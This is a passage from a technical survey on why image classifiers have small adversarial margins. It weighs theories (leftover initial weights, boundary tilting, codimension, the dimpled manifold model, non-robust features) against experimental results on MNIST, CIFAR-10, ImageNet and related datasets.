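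When an input $x$ activates a neuron, gradient descent adds some multiple of $x$ to that neuron's weight vector. Every training input lies in the subspace, so every update does too. The part of $w_i$ perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random initial value throughout training.

These leftover random weights contribute to the slope of $N$. At a given input, the gradient is the sum of $u_i w_i$ over the active neurons. In the standard initialisation that Melamed and colleagues assume, the entries of $w_i$ have variance $1/d$ and each $u_i$ is $1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$. If $k$ neurons are active and $\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions are perpendicular to the data, the off-manifold gradient typically has length $\sqrt{k\ell/(md)}$. The theorem guarantees at least

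$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}}$$

with probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$. For a 20-dimensional subspace of a 3,072-dimensional space and half the neurons active, the typical length is 0.70 and the guaranteed length is 0.50.

A steep slope doesn't guarantee a nearby boundary, because the slope may flatten further out. A second theorem proves that a boundary point exists. It gives a single direction, perpendicular to the data, that works with high probability for any input in the subspace. One class has to move one way along it and the other class the opposite way. The distance is at most

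$$8\sqrt{2}\;N(x)\,\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}}$$

for an input with positive $N(x)$, where $k'$ is the number of active neurons that favour the other class.

This second theorem requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which allows at most eight hidden neurons in the example with 3,072 dimensions. Melamed and colleagues call this condition a technical limitation of their proof. The guaranteed distance is also large, about 45 times the network's output if $k'$ is a quarter of the neurons. The theorem is more useful for showing how the distance scales with the dimensions than for estimating the distance itself.

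The leftover weights also seem too small to explain the margins of real networks. With an off-manifold slope of 0.7 and a logit difference of 5, the first-order distance would be about 7, but Paiton and colleagues found distances below 0.25 for most images on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Deep networks, which the theorems don't cover, may amplify the leftover slope from layer to layer.

Regularisation should remove the untrained part of the weights left over from initialisation. With the common penalty on the squared size of the weights, each training step multiplies this part by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, 80,000 steps would shrink it to about 2% of its starting length. Practitioners often use settings of this order, and the resulting image classifiers are still easy to fool, so leftover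 weights are probably not the whole explanation.

Starting with smaller weights has a similar effect. Melamed and colleagues divided the initial first-layer weights of a three-layer network by various factors. They trained it on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and separately on MNIST images reduced to their first 32 principal components, then attacked 200 points in each case. Smaller initial weights lengthened both the off-manifold and the unrestricted distances but hardly changed the distance within the data subspace, so the trained networks differed in the same way as classifiers A and B.

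The 65 MNIST pixels that are always zero meet the theorems' assumption exactly. In a fully connected network that receives raw pixel values, the weights attached to those pixels get no updates from the data. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so other parts of the image train the weights applied to those pixels.

Most directions in real data have small but nonzero variance. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 principal components account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10 and 216 account for 95%. Training would make small updates to the weights in the remaining directions. Curvature adds another difficulty, because a direction perpendicular to the manifold at one image can lie along it at another, and training on the second image then changes the weights in that direction. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

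### Tilting the boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had earlier shown that a linear classifier can have a large off-manifold gradient at no cost in accuracy. Take a linear classifier whose weight vector $c$ has length 1, so that its score at an image is also the distance to the boundary. Let $z$ be a perpendicular direction of length 1 in which every image has the coordinate zero. Tilting the boundary by an angle $\theta$ means replacing $c$ with

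$$c_\theta = \cos\theta\; c + \sin\theta\; z$$

and multiplying the constant term of the score by $\cos\theta$. Since $z$ contributes nothing for any image in the data, every score becomes $\cos\theta$ times the old one. All the signs stay the same, so the tilted classifier makes exactly the same predictions on the data.

The distances to the boundary also shrink by a factor of $\cos\theta$. They halve at 60°, fall to about a tenth at 84° and approach zero as $\theta$ nears 90°. The restricted margin doesn't change, because the score and the on-manifold gradient shrink by the same factor. In the example above, the boundary of classifier A is tilted by 76° and that of classifier B by 14°.

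If the data vary a little along $z$, increasing the tilt changes the predictions only slightly. Tanay and Griffin work out a case in which the variance along $z$ is a millionth of the variance along $c$. Increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the images, but typical distances to the boundary fall to about a sixth of their original values.

If the training images have exactly zero variance along a direction, they give no reason to prefer one tilt of the boundary along it over another. With a little variance, tilting the boundary can help a classifier fit accidental differences between training images. Tanay and Griffin found that support vector machines with weak regularisation tilted the boundary along low-variance directions and overfitted the training data. With very strong regularisation, the boundary approached the one halfway between the two class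 averages.

If a boundary tilts because of overfitting, its unrestricted margin would be small and test accuracy would be poor, so the margin would help predict accuracy. But a tilt left over from the initial weights would shrink the margin without affecting accuracy.

Tanay and Griffin's analysis covers linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) applies the idea to deep networks and conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions, which would keep adversarial examples closer to the data manifold.

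A high ambient dimension doesn't force a boundary to tilt. Tanay and Griffin made images of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half was random noise and whose right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on them gave no weight to the noisy half and equal weight to each pixel in the other half. The boundary point nearest to an image has a grey right half, which people also see as halfway between the classes. It lies 0.5 × √5,000, or about 35, from the original image, even though the images have 10,000 dimensions.

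### The space around the manifold

The codimension of a manifold is the number of off-manifold directions at each point, which equals the ambient dimension minus the manifold's dimension. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that a high codimension makes small margins likely because training data cover so little of the space around the manifold.

For every image on the manifold to have a margin of at least $\varepsilon$, the classifier has to be right throughout a tube containing all points within $\varepsilon$ of the manifold. The manifold may have only 20 dimensions, but the tube has all 3,072. Suppose a classifier is right within a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around every training image. At a distance $t$ along a flat manifold from a training image, the ball's radius in the off-manifold directions has shrunk from $\varepsilon$ to $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2-t^2}$.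 The ball therefore covers only a fraction

$$\left(1-\frac{t^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)^{(d-k)/2}$$

of the tube's cross-section, where $d-k$ is the codimension. For a codimension of 3,052, moving by just a tenth of the radius reduces this fraction to about two in ten million.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell derive an upper limit on the fraction of the tube that the balls cover. In one of their examples, the data fill a flat region and the training points form a regular grid on it, spaced so that the balls just cover the region. For a 20-dimensional region in 3,072-dimensional space, their formula gives a fraction of about $10^{-20}$. A classifier can therefore be correct on the entire manifold, and within some distance of every training image, while its behaviour in nearly all of the tube remains undetermined.

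There is room for errors near the manifold, but whether a classifier makes them depends on the learning method as well as the codimension. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the class of the closest training image, does well in the same setting. When the training images are dense, the region closest to each one extends far in the off-manifold directions, so a small step off the manifold rarely changes the class of the nearest image. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compared this classifier with a learner that is guaranteed to be right only within balls around the training images. In their example, the two classes lie on parallel flat regions of dimension $k$. The learner with the balls needs at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many training images for the same robustness, or 1,024 times as many when $k = 20$.

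The parallel regions are also an example of classes on separate manifolds, where even the best possible boundary lies in the gap between them. An off-manifold boundary point is therefore a problem only when it is much closer to the input than the other class is.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, offer an explanation of nearby errors that doesn't depend on leaving the manifold. For a simple artificial dataset, they prove a limit on how far away the nearest misclassified point can be on average. This limit depends on the classifier's error rate and holds for every type of classifier, and the networks they trained came close to it. According to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, the data lay on two 499-dimensional spheres, one inside the other, in a 500-dimensional space, so the codimension is only 1. The nearby errors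 also lay on the spheres.

Both effects may be present in natural images. Gilmer and colleagues' argument requires a manifold with many dimensions, where even a small region of errors is close to most other points on the manifold. This effect should be weaker with an intrinsic dimension of a few dozen. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's argument applies even if a classifier makes no errors on the manifold.

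### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes an account of how training brings the boundary close to the data. In its simplest example, a flat sheet of data lies at half height in a cube, with clusters of red and blue points arranged like a chessboard. The trained boundary lay almost flat along the sheet, with shallow bumps, called dimples, that took it slightly below the red clusters and slightly above the blue ones. It did not form the vertical walls between clusters that one might expect.

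The model divides training into two phases. In the clinging phase, which comes first and is usually fast, the boundary moves close to the whole manifold. In the dimpling phase, which is usually slower, the boundary bends to put each training image on the correct side. Dimpling is easier if the classifier's score changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold, because even a shallow dimple then gives a large difference in score. The nearest boundary point is perpendicular to the manifold, while the other class is much farther away along it.

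In the dimpled manifold model, training creates the off-manifold slope, whereas in the theorem about untrained weights the slope is left over from the random initialization. The two don't contradict each other, because a sheet at half height doesn't pass through the origin. Its points have a vertical coordinate of 0.5, so training changes the vertical weights.

To look for the two phases in high-dimensional images, Shamir and colleagues measured the distance from test images to the decision boundary of a CIFAR-10 network. The average distance fell quickly over the first few epochs (passes through the training set), then fluctuated without falling further. This result fits the model, but it doesn't show that the boundary runs along the manifold, because any process that makes the scores steeper early in training could shorten the distances in the same way.

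#### Attacks on and off the manifold

They also measured how far attacks had to move an image in different directions. To approximate the manifold, they trained autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers (its latent coordinates) and then reconstruct it. Changing each latent coordinate slightly gave them a set of on-manifold directions. Each attack took repeated steps along the classifier's gradient until the predicted class changed. In the restricted versions, they first projected each step onto either the on-manifold or the off-manifold directions.

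The table gives the mean distances, with the unrestricted ones calculated from the reported percentages. The last column is $\sqrt{d/m}$, the factor that a random subspace of the same dimension would give.

| Dataset | Latent dimensions | Unrestricted distance | On-manifold distance | On-manifold / unrestricted | Off-manifold / unrestricted | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 1.01 | 3.68 | 3.6 | 1.03 | 7.0 |
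| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 0.30 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 1.01 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 5.7 | 1.02 | 6.5 |

Shamir and colleagues take the large gap between on-manifold and off-manifold distances as support for their model. But on MNIST and ImageNet, the on-manifold distance grew by less than it would in a random subspace. The off-manifold distance grew by 1 to 3%, about the same as the 1 to 2% expected from removing 16 to 3,584 random directions from the search.

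Only CIFAR-10 exceeds the random factor, and its on-manifold distance is imprecise. The stated length of each on-manifold step was 1.2, and the attack stopped at the first step that changed the class. The mean distance of 1.87 is therefore less than two steps and could include a large overshoot. The unrestricted attack used steps of 0.12. If both attacks overshot by half a step on average, correcting for it would lower the ratio from 6.2 to about 5.3.

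Shamir and colleagues' other measurement gives a similar result. They took unrestricted adversarial examples and divided the length of each displacement by the length of its on-manifold part. The mean ratio was 3.7 for MNIST (7.0 for random vectors), 5.6 for CIFAR-10 (4.9) and 5.5 for ImageNet (6.5). The displacements were nearly perpendicular to the manifold, but on MNIST and ImageNet they were less perpendicular than random vectors. They suggest that MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier can handle it.

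The on-manifold part of the displacement accounted for only 8%, 4% and 2% of the change in the logit difference. These percentages add little evidence beyond the ratios above. When a displacement is parallel to the gradient of a nearly linear score, its on-manifold part accounts for the same share of the change in score as of the squared length, and those ratios imply squared-length shares of about 7%, 3% and 3%.

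The approximate manifolds are also far from the images. The average distance between a test image and its reconstruction was 2.1 for MNIST, 7.9 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet, in each case much more than the distance to the boundary. The mean squared errors reported with these averages imply smaller distances, but for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet even these exceed the unrestricted attack distance. Shamir and colleagues calculated the on-manifold directions at the reconstruction and applied them at the original image, where the true directions may differ.

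The appearance of the changes is better evidence than the distances in the table that the autoencoder's directions have some connection with the data. On-manifold attacks added a loop to a 7 to make it a 9, and recoloured an aeroplane and shortened its wings to make it a bird. Off-manifold attacks added noise around the object. A random subspace would match those distances fairly well, but it wouldn't add loops or shorten wings. On ImageNet, the changes were too small to see clearly.

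#### What the model leaves out

The sheet in the cube has only one off-manifold direction, whereas natural images have thousands. Paiton and colleagues found 50 perpendicular routes to a nearby boundary for each CIFAR-10 image. This implies that the boundary bends in several off-manifold directions, which a sheet with dimples can't show.

Shamir and colleagues also use the dimpled manifold model to explain an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who trained a network only on adversarial examples, each labelled with the wrong class that an earlier network had given it. The new network still classified many ordinary test images correctly. In the model, the adversarial examples form a copy of the manifold shifted across the first network's boundary, and training on the wrong labels puts the new network's boundary in almost the same place. Ilyas and colleagues instead attribute the result to patterns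 in the images that help prediction but that people don't notice. Shamir and colleagues accept that the two explanations can be compatible, so the result isn't evidence for one over the other.

### Does a higher ambient dimension make margins smaller?

If margins are small because there are many off-manifold directions, larger images should be easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested this with the same pictures at four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They used three datasets: photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), photographs of food (Food-30), and AI-generated pictures sorted by the program that made them (ResynthDB). They trained 192 networks, combining four network designs with four types of training or defence.

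Each network's robustness was measured as the smallest mean squared change per pixel value found to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each image size, the required change fell between the smallest and largest images by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and more than 20 on ResynthDB.

The margin is the ordinary distance, and it increased. Multiplying the change per pixel value by the number of values and taking the square root gives this distance.

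| Dataset | Change per value, 64 pixels | Change per value, 400 pixels | Distance, 64 pixels | Distance, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.00067 | 0.000043 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.00032 | 0.000057 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.000071 | 0.0000033 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Distances between images also grow with size, by a factor of about 400/64, or 6.25. The margins of the most robust networks grew by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.6, so they shrank relative to the distances between images. The margins of some undefended networks shrank even in absolute terms. On ResynthDB, the margin of a standard ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, fell from about 0.29 to 0.16.

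A linear classifier behaved differently in an earlier test. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST images of the digits 3 and 7 from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. The distance needed to make it misclassify 99% of the test digits grew from 4.6 to 31, almost in proportion to the width, so the extra pixels caused no relative loss of margin. However, these images were enlargements with some added noise, and the larger images in the 2026 study contained real detail that the smaller ones lacked, so the difference could come from the classifiers or from the images.

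Some theories hold that high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples inevitable for any classifier. They typically assume that each class is spread widely over pixel space. To test this assumption, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box around the images of each class, aligned with the class's principal components, and estimated the box's volume. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixel values grew. At such small volumes, one well-known guarantee of adversarial examples gives a probability below zero, so it guarantees nothing. A robust classifier may therefore exist for such data, even though the networks in the study became easier to attack on larger images.

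The results for one of the four network designs cast doubt on dimension as the cause. This design uses CLIP's image encoder, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues left unchanged and which needs every image resized to 224 by 224 pixels. As image size rose from 64 to 256 pixels, the required change per value for the undefended version still fell by a factor of 3.6 on Food-30 and 10 on ResynthDB. If the attack altered the images before resizing, the 64-pixel images restricted it to about a twelfth of the encoder's input dimensions, and the rule for random subspaces would predict a factor of about 12. If it altered them after resizing, the ambient dimension was the same at every size, and something else must have caused the fall, such as the extra detail in the larger images.

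Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes mainly from high-dimensional geometry together with the distribution of real images, or from the architecture of deep networks.

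## Measuring whether the shortest perturbations leave the manifold

Testing directly whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold requires measuring their distance from it. For photographs, the manifold can only be approximated, so Stutz and colleagues built a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly.

### Letters with a known manifold

The FONTS dataset contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, as greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. A program draws each letter, then shifts, shears, scales and rotates it by random amounts. Six numbers describe these changes, so the images of one letter in one typeface form a six-dimensional manifold in the 784-dimensional pixel space. The program is differentiable, so gradient descent can find the six numbers that bring the drawn letter closest to any given image.

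Stutz and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on these images. They then ran an attack that may change each pixel value by up to 0.3 and stops as soon as the predicted class changes. For each adversarial example, they searched for the nearest image on the manifold, keeping the letter and typeface fixed. This nearest image was almost always the original test image, so the adversarial example's distance to the manifold was nearly the full length of its displacement from the test image. The displacements therefore left the manifold at close to a right angle.

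The exact manifold of EMNIST is unknown, so they approximated it with the subspace spanned by the differences between the test image and 50 neighbouring images. The result was the same. Adversarial examples built to stay near the manifold were clearly closer to this subspace, so the measurement can distinguish them from those built without that constraint.

These angles are weak evidence about classifiers, because a random displacement would produce nearly the same angles. On average, only 6/784 (0.8%) of its squared length would lie along a six-dimensional tangent space, so its distance from a flat manifold would be 99.6% of its length. With 50 tangent dimensions, that distance would be 97% of its length.

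The attack also starts from a randomly perturbed image and doesn't minimise the length of the displacement, so some of the perpendicular part could come from the starting noise. But the result held for an attack by Carlini and Wagner that penalises this length.

Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. Training brings the loss (the error measure it minimises) close to zero on the data. If the loss is constant along the manifold near an image, its slope is zero in every direction along the manifold, so its gradient is perpendicular to the manifold.

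This works only if the loss is exactly constant. With two classes and logit difference $g$, the usual loss is $\log(1+e^{-g})$, and its gradient always points opposite to the gradient of $g$. If $g$ varies between 8 and 12 along the manifold, the loss stays below 0.0004 and looks constant, but $g$ still has a slope along the manifold. A small loss makes the loss gradient short but doesn't determine its direction.

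### Perturbations split by principal component

Mouton examined displacements closer to the shortest ones, using the boundary points that the modified DeepFool found with quarter steps. The networks came from four tasks in the public benchmark: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-10 with augmented images, CINIC-10 (a larger dataset similar to CIFAR-10) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). For each task, Mouton took the networks with the best, median and worst test accuracy and computed the displacements for 10,000 images per network.

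Each displacement is a sum of steps along the principal components of the training data. For each image, Mouton divided the length of each step by the length of the longest one, then added up the results for each component over all images. Each component's share is its total divided by the total for all components.

| Components | Share of the data's variance | Share of the displacement |
|---|---|---|
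| Top | 70% | under about 1% |
| Middle | 29% | most of the rest |
| Lowest | 1% | about 40 to 80% |

The top components' share of the displacement is under 1%, which may be no lower than chance because there are so few of them. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 components hold 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10. Since components are ordered from highest to lowest variance, reaching 70% takes at most 77 of the 3,072, and probably far fewer. A displacement spread evenly across all components would give these a share of at most 2.5%.

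The lowest components' share is also hard to interpret, because adding absolute sizes gives small steps more weight than they have in the distance. If a displacement has 100 steps of size 1 and 2,972 steps of size 0.1, the small steps make up 75% of the sum of absolute sizes but only 23% of the squared length.

Mouton's comparison of individual components is more informative. Each of the lowest components contributes little, but there are so many that their total is large. The middle components contribute the most per component, which an even spread can't explain. The networks' scores therefore seem to be steepest in directions where real images vary, though not by much. Mouton treats the top components as on-manifold and concludes that the results support the off-manifold theory. That conclusion depends on counting the middle components as off-manifold, even though they hold 29% of the variance.

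Within each task, the three networks had similar profiles, except that the worst network differed somewhat in three of the four tasks. The similarity could help explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

An attack can also be restricted to the manifold, but then even a short path may lead to an image of another class. Stutz and colleagues therefore define an on-manifold adversarial example by its true class. If the original image has class $y$, the altered image $\tilde x$ must get a different prediction from the classifier, while the true probabilities still satisfy

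$$p(y\mid\tilde x) > p(y'\mid\tilde x)\quad\text{for every other class } y'.$$

On FONTS, they met this condition by letting the attack change only the six transformation numbers, so an A stayed an A. They also used EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale images of clothing) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces, which the networks classified as male or female). For these, they trained a separate generative model for each class and searched its latent space.

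On-manifold adversarial examples existed for all four datasets but were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes were mostly meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. On CelebA, the generative models were poor and most of the images looked unrealistic.

With a single generative model for all classes, some images crossed into another class even when the allowed change in each latent coordinate was cut from 0.3 to 0.1. Training on them slightly lowered test accuracy.

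#### Success rates and test error

Stutz and colleagues varied test error without changing the type of network by training on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each training set size. As the training set grew, test error fell and so did the success rate of on-manifold attacks. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, except for networks with adversarial training.

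They conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalization. This is partly true by definition, because a misclassified on-manifold image whose true class is unchanged is an error that could appear in a test set. But the success rate counts only images the network originally classified correctly, so the experiment does show that networks with more test errors also have more errors near the images they classify correctly.

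The result for ordinary attacks is less informative for fully connected networks, because the success rate stayed close to 100% at every level of test error and could not have shown a difference in margins. On CelebA, Stutz and colleagues also measured the average perturbation size and again found no relationship with test error. Paiton and colleagues similarly found that the training method affected the distance to the boundary much more than test accuracy did.

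Adversarial training with on-manifold examples provides stronger evidence than these correlations, because it changes the networks directly. On FONTS, it improved test accuracy substantially, especially with few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and almost disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative models were less accurate. The benefit returned when Stutz and colleagues replaced the generative models with shifts, rotations and similar transformations chosen to fool the network. Choosing these transformations at random helped less.

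### The claimed trade-off between robustness and accuracy

The requirement that the true class stay the same also matters for an argument by Tsipras and colleagues that a classifier can't be both robust and accurate. Stutz and colleagues examine a two-dimensional version. The label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate equals the label 90% of the time, and the second has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean 3 or −3, depending on the label.

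A classifier that uses only the second coordinate is right 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who can shift that coordinate by 6 can fool it. A classifier that doesn't use the second coordinate is right at most 90% of the time. Making a classifier resist the attack therefore seems to lower its accuracy.

But the shift changes the true class. Suppose an input has label 1, a first coordinate of −1 and a second coordinate of 3. The attack changes the second coordinate to −3, and the label −1 is then about 590 million times more likely than 1 under the data distribution. A classifier that changes its prediction is correct, and the altered input isn't an adversarial example under this definition.

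Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their objection depends on the definition. It also doesn't explain why real networks lose accuracy in adversarial training. They attribute that loss to the networks having to learn off-manifold noise patterns as well as the task. On FONTS, adversarially trained networks matched the accuracy of ordinary ones when given 1.5 to 2 times as many training images.

The definition also applies only to images that the data distribution can produce, because the probability of a class given an image is not well defined for other images. An ordinary adversarial example that has left the manifold therefore has no true class in this sense, and researchers assume that its class is unchanged because the alteration is small.

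### Errors on an exactly known manifold

Gilmer and colleagues showed that nearby errors can lie on the manifold even when a network makes almost no errors. Their task was to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on, in 500 dimensions and with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new random points.

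They then searched for errors on the inner sphere by taking small steps that increased the network's loss. After each step, they rescaled the point to length 1, which kept it exactly on the manifold and in the same class. The nearest error they found was 0.18 away on average. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

Errors can be this rare and this close because of how area is distributed on a high-dimensional sphere. To keep errors as far as possible from a typical point, one would gather them all into a cap around one pole. But almost all of the sphere's area lies near the equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area reaches nearly that far. For a classifier with accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues' limit on the average distance to the nearest error is about

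$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on the standard normal distribution with a fraction $p$ of the probability below it. For 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and only 0.23 at one error in ten million.

A simpler network shows how such errors arise. Its score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2 - 1,$$

where the $z_i$ are the point's coordinates along 500 perpendicular axes, and a positive score means the outer sphere. The network is right everywhere only if every $\alpha_i$ is between $1/1.3^2$, or 0.59, and 1. At a random point, the squared coordinates are all small, so values of $\alpha_i$ that are too high and too low cancel out. At a point that lies mostly along one axis, a wrong value for that axis causes an error.

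After the network was trained on a million points, most of the 500 values were outside the correct range, although it made no errors on 20 million random points. When Gilmer and colleagues supplied new points throughout training, all the values were correct and there were no adversarial examples on the spheres.

This disproves the claim that adversarial examples always lie off the manifold. It doesn't show where the shortest unrestricted displacement leads, because the search stayed on the sphere. The effect also depends on the manifold's dimension. Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first type of network in 10 to 100 dimensions, and their attack found no errors below 100 dimensions. On a manifold of natural images with only a few dozen dimensions, errors probably have a more ordinary cause. The networks that Stutz and colleagues attacked had measurable test error, so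 on-manifold errors close to some test images are not surprising.

### Training on wrong labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues ran the wrong-label experiment to test whether adversarial perturbations carry information about real classes. They altered each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, then trained a new network only on the altered images, labelled with their target classes.

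In one version of the experiment, the target class was random. An image's visible content is then almost unrelated to its label, although the alterations may add a little visible evidence for the target class. In the other version, the original class determined the target, so all cats might be labeled "dog". A network that learned from the visible content would classify every real cat as a dog and score close to 0%.

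In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50. They also made perturbations that fool one network but not others trained in the same way, by altering each image so that the attacked network's prediction moved towards the target class while four other networks kept predicting the original class. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

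| Training images | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Adversarial, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Adversarial, target set by class | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |
| Fools one network only, random target | – | – | 11.3% |
| Fools one network only, target set by class | – | – | 7.8% |

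Networks trained on ordinary adversarial examples did much better than the 10% accuracy that guessing would give on CIFAR-10, even when the visible content matched the wrong class.

Ilyas and colleagues explain this with non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. They also trained five types of network on adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50. The types that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This fits the idea that different networks rely on the same patterns.

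#### Informative directions with little variance

Their analysis of two normally distributed classes shows how a pattern can be both informative and easy to reverse. If the classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best classifier classifies $x$ by the sign of $x\cdot\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. When the coordinates are uncorrelated, the weight on each coordinate is its entry in $\mu$ divided by its variance.

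Suppose the data have two coordinates, A and B. Along A, the class means are 1 and −1 and the standard deviation is 1. Along B, the means are 0.01 and −0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.01. Both coordinates are equally informative, but their weights are 1 and 100. At the mean of the first class, the score is 1 + 1 = 2. The nearest point on the boundary is 2/√10,001 ≈ 0.02 away, almost exactly in the direction of B.

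Principal component analysis would rank B far below A, since B has only a ten-thousandth of A's variance. An analysis like Mouton's would find that nearly all of the shortest displacement lies in a low-variance direction and might classify it as off-manifold, even though B carries half of the information about the class. A restricted margin that omits B would leave out a pattern that the best classifier needs, and would measure a distance of 2 along A, which is a hundred times longer.

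### Class information or geometry

Shamir and colleagues explain the wrong-label experiment with the dimpled manifold model. Their explanation doesn't require real images to contain such patterns. In their example, the classes are cats and guacamole, and the manifold is a sheet at height zero. The first network classifies anything above its boundary as a cat. This boundary passes below the cats, at height $-\varepsilon$, and above the guacamole, at height $\varepsilon$.

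The attack moves the cats down to $-2\varepsilon$ and the guacamole up to $2\varepsilon$. The lowered cats are then labeled "guacamole" and the raised guacamole "cat". In the model, the second network's boundary first clings to the shifted images, then bends back by $\varepsilon$ to put each one on the correct side for its new label. It ends at $-\varepsilon$ where the cats were and at $\varepsilon$ where the guacamole was, just like the first network's boundary, so the second network classifies the real images correctly.

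This explanation requires the boundary to follow the shifted images closely. A flat boundary at height zero would also separate them perfectly, because every image labelled "cat" is at $2\varepsilon$ and every image labelled "guacamole" is at $-2\varepsilon$. But it would run through the real images and classify them no better than chance. If real cats were slightly higher on average than real guacamole, the flat boundary would classify many of them correctly. Ilyas and colleagues argue that real images do differ in this way.

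A wrong-label experiment on artificial data in an exactly flat subspace could distinguish between the two explanations. The attack would use only directions perpendicular to the subspace, along which the unperturbed data don't vary. The second network should do no better than chance if those directions can help only by carrying class information, but it should still do well if the dimpled manifold model is right.

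The two accounts also imply different effects of adversarial training. According to Shamir and colleagues, it deepens the dimples but hardly changes the distance to the boundary along the manifold. In the feature-based account, the network learns to use different patterns, so its behaviour along the manifold could change considerably.

In the example with cats and guacamole, any perturbation that crosses the boundary should help create a shifted copy of the manifold. But Crawford and colleagues found that training on perturbations that fool only one network gave accuracies close to chance, as Nakkiran had found in an earlier experiment. This is some evidence for the account based on shared features.

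The result is harder to interpret when the target is set by class, because keeping the other four networks at the original class may strengthen patterns that point to the wrong label. With random targets, such patterns are unrelated to the label, and accuracy was still only 11.3%.

A defender of the dimpled manifold model could reply that real images have thousands of off-manifold directions, so perturbations that fool only one network might scatter among them and never form a coherent copy of the manifold. The defender would then need to explain why ordinary perturbations don't scatter too. Shamir and colleagues list the closely related question of why adversarial examples transfer between networks as their main open problem.

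### Perturbations specific to one network

Both kinds of perturbation occur in ordinary attacks, and Crawford and colleagues measured how common each is. For every adversarial example, they compared the average class probabilities that four other networks gave to the original and altered images. They divided the difference by its typical value for two real images of the classes involved. A result near 0 means the perturbation barely changes the other networks' outputs, and a result near 1 means it changes them about as much as a real change of class would.

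About 40% of the successful adversarial examples against a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 scored below 0.1 when each pixel value could change by at most 3/255. This share fell to 14.5% at a limit of 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Small perturbations are therefore more often specific to one network, while large ones nearly always use patterns that other networks share.

The attack optimized for high confidence in the target class within each limit rather than for the nearest boundary point, but the trend still suggests that the shortest perturbations include many that are specific to one network. In a separate measurement, perturbations built from the patterns the networks share had to have an average length of 0.38 to fool the attacked network.

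An unrestricted margin may then depend partly on accidental features of one network's boundary. Crawford and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly, affects mainly these features. It reduced the share of network-specific examples from 40% to 16% at a limit of 3/255, but the average distance for perturbations that use shared patterns stayed at 0.38. Two networks could therefore have different unrestricted margins but be equally sensitive to the patterns they use to recognise classes.

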